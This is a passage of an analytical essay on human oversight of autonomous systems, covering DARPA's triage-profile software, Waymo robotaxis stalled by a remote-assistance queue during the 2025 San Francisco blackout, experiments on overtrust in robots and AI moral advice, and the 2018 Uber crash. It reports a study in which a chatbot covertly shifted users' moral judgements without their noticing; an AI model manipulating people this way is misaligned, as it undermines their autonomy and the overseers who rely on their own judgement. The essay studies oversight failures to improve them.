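*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and contrasts this with technical measures such as error rates. The definition is useful because it covers what people would do as well as how they feel. But the experiments match the software to the person judging it. A medic who puts comrades first will probably approve of software that does the same, and a medic with poor judgement may approve of poor decisions. The tests therefore show whether people trust software that resembles them, but not whether the software resembles a medic whom others have good reason to trust.

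Experts can also misplace their trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians sometimes relied most on incorrect AI output, and puts this over-reliance at 23.9% for one of the systems it tested. Those cases had correct answers to check against. Misplaced trust would be harder to detect in triage dilemmas that have no agreed answer.

The programme replies that there is no single right answer, so the usual tests of accuracy don't apply. This is fair for some choices, such as whether to stay with one patient or look for others. But an answer can still be wrong even when there is no single right one. Software that misreads a pulse has made a mistake, however faithfully it follows a medic's values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that people deciding whether to delegate should also consider how accurate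 the agent's beliefs are and which actions it can take. Kitware already creates simulated patients with injuries and vital signs, so researchers could at least compare how many would survive under different profiles.

### The conflict with impartial triage

Merit focus and affiliation focus can put a casualty first for reasons unrelated to the wound. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, for enemies as well as comrades. A medic breaks this rule by treating a comrade before a more urgently wounded enemy, and software that copies the medic could repeat the violation wherever an army installs it.

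*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. The baseline software treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When the researchers set it to a high level of moral desert, it treats the other person first because they have more "moral merit". The Convention doesn't govern ordinary thefts, but the same setting could make a badly wounded attacker wait on a battlefield.

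The British trials measured preferences about affiliation without necessarily endorsing them, and they asked about cases where the injuries were comparable, so something other than urgency had to decide. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that leaving out the profile wouldn't make the software neutral, because one model chose the answers labelled high on an attribute about 61% of the time before anyone set it to do so. The programme has ethical and legal advisers, and Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that a personal profile can amplify bias, for instance against patients with severe disabilities. They want profiles to complement official medical standards without overriding them.

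That would be a good safeguard if the software enforced it. It could sort casualties by urgency first and use the profile only when two are equally urgent. But a preference for comrades would then add little, since the software could break ties by treating the nearest casualty or choosing at random. A profile would be easier to defend if it covered only choices that medical standards leave to the medic, such as when to search for more casualties.

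Merit focus is also hard to apply in practice, because sensors can measure a pulse but can't identify who caused an explosion. In the robber case, the police have told the ambulance crew who is to blame. Few people would know this in the first minutes of a mass-casualty event, and software that acted on a rumour could deny urgent care to the wrong person.

### When the profile does not fit

Cohn and colleagues assume that a medic's attributes remain stable even when the medic's behaviour changes. For example, a medic who cares most about the number of lives saved might start with casualties who are likely to survive, then move on to critical ones once enough people are safe. Cohn and colleagues treat this as the same value applied in a new context. They may be right, but the assumption makes the theory hard to test, because almost any change in behaviour could be explained this way.

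They reply to the charge of oversimplifying people by saying that a distribution also records how much a person's choices vary. But it doesn't record why they vary. Cole might favour comrades only under fire, when the unit needs them back on their feet. Another medic with the same curve might favour only comrades who are friends. The software would treat the two medics as identical until a situation arose in which they would choose differently.

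The second phase's estimates of relevance could help the software ignore attributes that don't matter in a particular case. A survey-trained robot in a care home could hand unfamiliar cases to a person, but that is less practical here because DARPA wants the software for emergencies in which nobody may be free to answer.

### Whether the medic is still in the loop

By the time the software makes a decision, the medic it imitates may be asleep, on another continent or dead. If the software acts unsupervised, the human is out of the loop, however closely the software imitates the medic. The medic influenced the decision beforehand but doesn't know about this casualty, so can't notice a mistake or reconsider. Smith and colleagues quote DARPA's aim of building software for "human-off-the-loop" decisions, and Kitware uses the same phrase for the second phase.

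Other statements give people a larger role. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek expects the research to support both fully automated decisions and versions that a human can override. Kitware's 2026 article says the software supports human judgement and doesn't override it. The same program could fit any of these descriptions, because a profile determines what the software chooses but not whether anyone has to approve it. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) keeps a person in the loop for a battlefield system that uses drones and wearable sensors to estimate how badly soldiers are hurt.

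A profile also differs from an instruction. People who fill in a questionnaire about their values know what they are asking for, but a medic who answers probes may reveal a preference for comrades without ever having decided that comrades should come first. The medic might be ashamed of this preference and would rather correct it, yet the software would act on it. Showing medics their profiles and letting them change the settings would bring the software closer to meaningful human control, though it would then follow the priorities they want to have instead of those their answers revealed.

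The argument from speed is also limited. Software can rank 200 casualties in seconds, but until medicbots exist, a person still has to walk over and treat each one. That person could often see that the ranking was wrong and change it. Dstl hopes that the principles of an experienced medic will guide other practitioners, which would put those practitioners on or in the loop. But a junior medic might find it hard to overrule software that appears to represent a respected senior's judgment.

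## Robotaxis that asked for more help than people could give

DARPA wants triage software for emergencies that leave no time to ask a person. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a project inside Google, instead designed its cars to send a request to remote staff when the software is uncertain how to proceed, and to wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco set off more requests than the staff could handle, and cars stood still in the streets.

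### The blackout

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. At some, the car requested confirmation from a person before going.

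Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. The cars had few problems at dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

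SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a city transport authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. That figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since the filing implies about two stops per car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, which would be a better measure of the harm.

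### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car starts each exchange with remote staff by requesting specific information, and that the car's software can use or reject their advice. The staff do not watch the cars continuously or steer them. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

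Remote staff see only what the car sends them, and that information may be out of date. The robotaxi company Zoox acknowledged this to a US senator's office when it wrote of staff whose "visual or audio information is stale". The delay is small on a good connection. Waymo reports a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

At a dark traffic light, the remote worker decides whether it is safe and appropriate for the car to go through. The worker is in the loop only when the car asks for help. The car's software therefore determines which crossings a person judges, much as the firefighting robot's score determined which decisions it handed over.

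The software can reject bad advice, but it doesn't always do so. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

Crossing a junction where the traffic light appears to be out is a traffic decision rather than a moral one. The rule is clear, and the robotaxi only needs to know whether the light is really out and whether anything is in the way. A robot that asks a person how to respond to a patient's refusal, or whether to attempt a risky rescue, also has to send a request and wait for someone to be free. Moral questions would probably take longer to answer, because a glance at a picture may be enough to judge a junction but not to decide which of two casualties should wait.

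### Why a well-staffed queue can fail

Suppose a company runs 600 robots, each of which asks for help once every two hours on average, and each request takes two minutes to answer. The staff receive 300 requests an hour. One person can answer 30 an hour, so the work would keep ten people busy. The company puts 15 on duty, one for every 40 robots, and together they can answer 450 requests an hour.

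This is generous if the robots ask independently of one another. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, nine requests in ten reach a person immediately, and the average wait is between two and three seconds. Chance variations mostly cancel out, so the hourly total would usually stay between about 265 and 335. They cancel out even more in a larger fleet, so the company can reasonably assign more robots to each person as it grows.

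Now the power fails and all 600 robots ask for help at once. The staff answer 15 requests every two minutes. After 40 minutes, 300 robots are still waiting, and the last one gets its answer after 80. The company set its staffing on the assumption that robots run into trouble independently, but a disaster gives them all the same trouble at the same time.

A robot that gets its answer will soon reach another dark traffic light. If it asks again after 15 minutes of driving, and the staff can still answer only 450 requests an hour, each of the 600 robots gets an answer every 80 minutes. It drives for 15 of those minutes and stands still for 65, so roughly 490 robots are stationary at any moment.

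The number of robots one person can oversee therefore depends on how much attention each robot needs. In normal conditions each robot needs one minute an hour, so one person working without a break could oversee at most 60. In the blackout each needs two minutes out of every 17, so the limit falls to eight.

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is about 43 cars per person, although some of the cars would have been off the road. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this is enough without knowing how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for that figure, and all of them refused to give it.

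### An ambulance behind a stopped car

When a single car can't determine how to proceed, stopping is a sensible default because a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over. But a stopped car can hold up other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists three cases from that day in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department. At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move one to make room for other crews. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked Grant Avenue while a crew was trying to reach a fire. A dispatcher called Waymo about it at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

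The surge in requests can't explain the car at the substation, which was there more than two hours before the surge began. The other two cases happened during the surge. SFMTA also warns that the city's records aren't enough to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline as well. The overload that left cars in the road therefore also delayed the calls that could have got them moved.

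A car that stops protects its passengers and the people in front of it, but shifts the risk to anyone waiting for an ambulance it delays. Nobody weighed those interests on the day. The designers had already settled the matter by making the car wait for an answer, presumably expecting one to come quickly. Any robot that waits for moral guidance has the same problem, because a person can make the choice only if they respond while there is still a choice to make.

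### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the 600 simultaneous requests in the example.

| Remedy | Change | Time until the last robot has its answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 staff answer 600 requests | 80 minutes |
| More staff | 30 staff | 40 minutes |
| Many more staff | 120 staff, one for every five robots | 10 minutes |
| Fewer requests | Robots settle nine cases in ten themselves | 8 minutes |
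| Shared answers | Each answer covers 20 robots | 4 minutes |
| Safer default | Robots wait at the kerb | 80 minutes, but out of the traffic |

Hiring is the least efficient of these. On a normal day, a staff of 120 would have enough work for ten people, and the rest would wait for a disaster. They also couldn't help if the robots lost their connection to them. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) first suspected a loss of mobile service. An earthquake could well cut the connection too, as can happen to rescue robots underground.

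Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and now says they need refining for a larger fleet. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert, so that managers can react sooner. Reducing requests is reasonable for traffic lights, where the rule is known. The equivalent for moral choices would be to raise the threshold above which a robot asks for help, but the robot would then make more of the grave decisions itself during a disaster, when such decisions are most frequent.

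Marking a region also gives many robots one answer, which works for the part of the question they share. The power is out at every junction in the region, but a cyclist may be crossing at only one of them. Similarly, a rescue service could decide once that all its robots should report each casualty and keep searching, but it couldn't decide in advance that a particular casualty can safely be left. Sharing an answer also spreads any mistake to every robot. If staff are wrong 1% of the time, 600 separate answers will contain about six errors. One answer sent to all 600 robots will usually be right, but 1% of the time it will be wrong for all of them.

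A better default helps even when remote staff don't answer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at a lower level of automation than Waymo's cars are supposed to have reached. Pulling over isn't always possible, though, because the car has to find a free space without help, which is hard in gridlock.

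The order in which staff answer requests matters too. Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests had made the delays worse. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. Waymo has since created a triage-type system, according to the hearing's account. In the example, a robot blocking an ambulance would wait about 41 minutes on average for an answer if staff gave it no priority, but would get one within four minutes if it went to the front of the queue. This would require no extra staff, but someone would have to know that the ambulance was there, so the hotline must not depend on the same overloaded people.

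### What critics and regulators have asked for

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He described an "operational management failure" in which Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. An earlier suspension would have kept cars from starting new trips, but those already out would still have had to get off the streets. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension.

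Koopman worries more about an earthquake. He said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that companies could handle one, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that a blackout was "not an edge case" in California. Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor, proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies.

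Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo initially withheld the number of stalled cars from the state commission as a trade secret. Waymo published its count of stops three weeks later. It argued that the blackout raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans, joint exercises and data on stops, with requirements that grow with fleet size.

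The commission has done little of this so far. Its staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) handles safe operation on the road. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covered permits, exemptions and airports but not emergency planning.

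California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. During the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent companies two messages to avoid the area before it called the hotline, so an order may achieve little if a car is stuck waiting for advice. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet, which would directly shorten the queue for advice. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV has since barred Waymo from freeways, but over incidents in construction zones.

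State legislators tried to regulate staffing. Their bill, SB 1246, at first required one remote worker for every three cars, and the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* records a change to one for every five. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help. The criticism is fair on a normal day, when most of those workers would have nothing to do. But in the example's blackout, even one worker for every five robots would leave some robots waiting ten minutes. By July, the bill required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Taken literally, this would require 600 people for the example's 600 robots.

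The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no ratio. Companies must maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, tell cities where their cars are when a whole fleet fails, and send technicians to cars that staff can't recover remotely. If the number of sessions depends on how many people are on duty, a company could meet the capacity rule and still have a long queue of cars waiting for help.

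IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law also allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The fine lets each company choose how to fix the problem and gives it a reason to help cars blocking ambulances first. But a car could hold up an ambulance for 29 minutes without triggering the fine.

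## People who follow the machine they are meant to judge

Waymo's remote staff could not answer every car in time, but even an overseer with enough time can fail by agreeing with whatever the robot proposes. In 2016, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard, Alan Wagner and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported an extreme example. People followed a guide robot during a staged fire, even though many had just watched it lose its way.

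### A guide robot in a staged fire

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's purpose. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some volunteers, it first went to the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

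The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left the way they came in, through a doorway with exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. That count leaves out four people, two who never left the room and two whom the researchers removed from the study, according to Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016).

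The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-ups with more obvious failures. Computerworld's *people trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* reports that five people followed the robot after seeing it break down, and that two followed its directions to a dark room with furniture piled inside. Robinette told R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Everyone who didn't follow it was therefore in one of the follow-ups, but these groups were too small to show which kind of failure puts people off most.

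Some volunteers said they followed the robot because of its sign. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The volunteers may not have felt in danger, may have wanted to be polite, or may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. These alternatives raise serious doubts, because someone who suspects a drill risks nothing by following the robot. But politeness can't be the whole explanation, since some volunteers questioned the robot when it made obvious errors during the fire.

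Also, nobody had asked the volunteers to judge the robot, and a person with that job might watch it more critically.

A staged fire is hard to repeat, because the participants must not know it is fake and the researchers have to show that it is safe. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) instead used an online simulation of an office, with 480 participants and a 40-second countdown. The robot either escorted people to an exit or stood still and pointed to the next robot along the route. In half the conditions, it had earlier led them in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. The table gives the share of people who followed the robot.

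| Robot | Nobody else around | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Escorts, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Points, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Points, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When nobody else was around, the escorting robot's mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, which could be chance with about 60 people in each group. The same mistake reduced the share by 33 points when a crowd was running the other way. People seem more willing to act on their doubts about a robot when other people offer them an alternative, which an overseer alone at a screen doesn't have.

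Nobody in the simulation was in danger, which may also explain why fewer people followed the robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger could make people trust a robot more, partly because they can then shift responsibility onto it. If so, overseers would question a robot least in emergencies.

### Advice on sacrificing one person to save five

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested whether people's deference to machines extends from facts, such as the location of an exit, to questions of right and wrong. In the online experiments of *Zombies in the Loop?* (2021), participants received an algorithm's advice and then had to decide an ethical dilemma. They trusted the advice when they knew nothing about the algorithm's training data, and even when they learned something about it that should have made them suspicious.

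In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), the same researchers asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. Participants read one answer, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and then judged a dilemma in which a runaway trolley was about to kill five people. In one version, they could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, they could stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge.

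The advice influenced judgements in both versions. It reversed the majority view in the bridge version, where most people normally oppose pushing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) repeated this version with 1,269 people and removed the reasons from half of the answers. The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger.

| Study and adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
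|---|---|---|
| 2023, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| 2023, moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
| 2025, ChatGPT with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| 2025, ChatGPT without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| 2025, moral advisor with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| 2025, moral advisor without reasons | 78% | 19% |

These gaps probably overstate the effect. Both studies counted only participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was (767 of 1,851 in the first study), and people who had ignored the advice were more likely to fail that check. Neither study had a group that received no advice, so the gaps measure the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice, not how far either kind moved people from their own view.

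In the first study, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made without it varied with the advice they had read. They estimated that only 67% of other people would have judged the same way unaided. An overseer influenced like this could sincerely certify that a decision was their own when it had come from the machine.

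Giving reasons with the advice made no significant difference, whoever gave it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, but in the Dutch triage experiment, software that advised on every patient did not significantly reduce participants' moral load.

### Results with newer models

According to the 2025 paper, ChatGPT stopped taking sides on the trolley problem some time ago. Declining to take sides protects users only when a chatbot recognises a dilemma, and everyday dilemmas are less obvious. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) therefore used ordinary conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than a language model, but the model's advice persuaded them just as much.

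In another of their studies, participants first used a real language model that gave either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice. They then received moral advice that appeared to come from the same model. The quality of the earlier advice made no difference to how persuasive they found the moral advice, just as the robot's detour had made no difference to whether people followed it in the smoke. Again, good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than a recommendation alone, but obviously absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People apparently check whether an answer looks acceptable, so they would reject a ridiculous recommendation but not a plausible bad one.

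The influence can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement, and four with a control chatbot. Only the first chatbot changed their views, making them stricter or more lenient as instructed. The effect sizes ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 (0.8 conventionally counts as large) and had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 two weeks later. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. The sample was small, and a care robot would not normally have such instructions, but an overseer who works with one robot every day will hear its views far more often than the participants heard the chatbot's.

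Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but it had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions. A nurse who feels revulsion at forcing medicine on a patient may therefore be less easily swayed by a machine's advice than one who is merely unsure.

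### How attention and skill fade

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An overseer may act on a wrong recommendation, as the volunteers did when they followed the robot away from the marked exit. An overseer may also miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a firefighting robot with a faulty sensor makes a grave decision without referring it to a human.

Even a diligent person can make either mistake. Suppose a nurse approves 50 choices a day for a medication robot that is wrong 1% of the time, and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking every choice would take 100 minutes a day and catch about one mistake every two days. If the nurse stops checking, most days will pass without visible harm, which will make checking seem less and less necessary.

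Overseers can also lose skill. A nurse who used to judge every refusal but now sees only the robot's proposals gets less practice at noticing the hesitation or confusion that should change the answer. Landes and colleagues cite philosophers who warn that reliance on AI could make people worse at moral judgement, but their experiments don't test this, and doing so would require following the same overseers for years. The loss of attention is better established. If skill fades as well, the automation conundrum gets worse, because the overseer who has to take over is also out of practice.

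### What an overseer has to add

The argument for sharing ethical choices depends on a person contributing judgement the robot lacks. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 choices, and 100 of them are wrong by the standards of the service that runs it. The table compares three overseers.

| Overseer | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices reversed | Wrong choices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
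| Ignores the robot and is right 80% of the time | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| Steps in selectively | 50 | 18 | 68 |

If the robot's error rate is e, and the overseer reverses a share c of its wrong choices and a share f of its right ones, the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. The overseer improves on the robot only if c is more than (1 − e)/e times f. If the robot is wrong once in ten choices, the overseer has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong choice as a right one. If it is wrong once in a hundred, the overseer has to be more than 99 times as likely. A more accurate robot is therefore harder to improve on, which may partly explain why adding a person lowered performance in many of the studies that Vaccaro and co-workers surveyed.

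If an overseer approves all 1,000 of a robot's decisions without judging them, the outcomes are the same as without a person, except that they come later and are recorded as approved by a human. Managers and patients may then worry less about the robot's mistakes because they believe someone is checking. In a seminar, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". That is too strong as a general claim, because in most experiments many people resist bad advice. But approvals alone don't show which overseers would resist it.

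### Asking the person first

Two experiments suggest that it would not be enough for triage software to hold back its recommendation until the physician has made a provisional choice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies or civilians, then had to recall which symbol had accompanied one of the images. They answered and rated their confidence before a humanoid robot gave its opinion. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with them at random.

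When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases. Their first answers had been right 72% of the time, but after a disagreement only 54% of their final answers were right. Changing answers at random just as often would have reduced accuracy to about 46%, so participants still used some of their own judgement. They were also more likely to keep answers they had felt confident about. The task tested memory rather than values, and it makes sense to consider a second opinion when you are unsure, but the participants gave too much weight to an adviser whose accuracy they had no way of knowing.

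In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After they had answered, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. The advice changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human.

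The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Sixteen returned to their original answers. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so repeating the question may have caused some of the changes. Still, a cadet's answer depended partly on which advice came last. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing values together, which would at least remove the advantage of coming last, but they didn't test this in their experiment.

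Asking physicians for their own answer before showing them the software's recommendation also leaves a record. A hospital could see how often a physician switched to the software's answer. When the physician's first answer differed from the recommendation, the hospital could ask a second physician, who should see neither, to decide.

### Withholding the recommendation

Better evidence supports giving people information without a recommendation, as the descriptive flags in the crisis-hotline experiment did. But people then also lose good recommendations, such as those that improved compliance in the Dutch triage experiment. A service could withhold recommendations for choices where bias would do the most harm and keep them for routine ones.

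Telling people that advice comes from a machine does not seem to weaken its influence. The evidence includes the ChatGPT studies and *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment with 1,572 people. AI advice encouraged them to break ethical rules for profit as strongly as human advice did, even when they knew its source.

Explanations are an unreliable safeguard too. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that a robot's explanations made people in a simulation more likely to follow it against the movement of a crowd. Explanations that described the consequences of a decision made overseers of the firefighting robot step in more often, but an explanation that only defends the robot's proposal may just make that proposal more convincing.

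Designers could also reverse the roles, so that the person decides and the machine checks. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), also by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, favours this arrangement because it found that people took advantage of a machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them. It would work better on a ward than in a blackout, because the person has to make every decision and the robot saves little time.

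### Training and the opposite error

Krügel and colleagues recommend teaching people about the limits of AI, and in the later paper also about ethics, but neither study tests such training. Webb and Hunt propose telling team members before a mission where a robot is likely to fail, and deliberately lowering their trust during the mission if its abilities no longer suit the task, but this is also untested. In the evacuation experiment, learning that the robot had broken down did little to deter people, while seeing it make errors in the fire made some of them question it. Overseers may therefore need to watch a robot fail at the job they will supervise, since hearing about its failures elsewhere might not change what they do.

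Too much distrust is also dangerous. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* that a single mistake caused a large loss of trust in their earlier experiments. In Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, only one person in 60 followed the pointing robots against the crowd, although those robots had made no mistakes. In a real building, following the crowd could send everyone to the same exit and cause a deadly crush.

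A general warning to distrust the robot could easily do more harm than good. Suppose the warning led the selective overseer in the example to correct 70 wrong choices instead of 50, but also to reverse 90 right ones instead of 18. That would leave 120 wrong choices, more than the robot would have made alone.

Questionnaires about trust are a poor way to detect either error. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett, in which 2,604 participants showed a significant aversion to artificial moral advisers. But in experiments by Landes and colleagues, participants who trusted the machine less than a human followed both equally, and Ikeda found no link between trust in AI and susceptibility to its advice. A hospital that surveyed its nurses might therefore conclude that they were too suspicious of a robot, even if they accepted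 almost all of its proposals.

A rescue service could test its overseers with exercises in which the robot sometimes makes a wrong proposal and sometimes a right one that looks odd. Counting how often overseers reverse each kind would give the service estimates of c and f for its own staff. None of the experiments described here tests whether such exercises make overseers more careful, and people may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary shift. If the service used test proposals during real work, the software would have to block any wrong one that an overseer approved.

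This works only for choices with an agreed answer, and the choice between the wounded adult and the child has none. The service could instead give the same case to several overseers, with the robot recommending the adult to half of them and the child to the rest, as Krügel and colleagues did with the trolley problem. If most overseers in each group followed the robot's recommendation, the service would know that its approval step added little human judgement to those decisions.

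## Who is responsible when a person oversees the robot

An overseer who relies too much on a machine may also have to answer for its mistakes. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. She was on the loop for everything the car did, since she was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

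### The last six seconds

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, reconstructs the events using data from the car's sensors and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
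| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
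| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software's designers also hadn't allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

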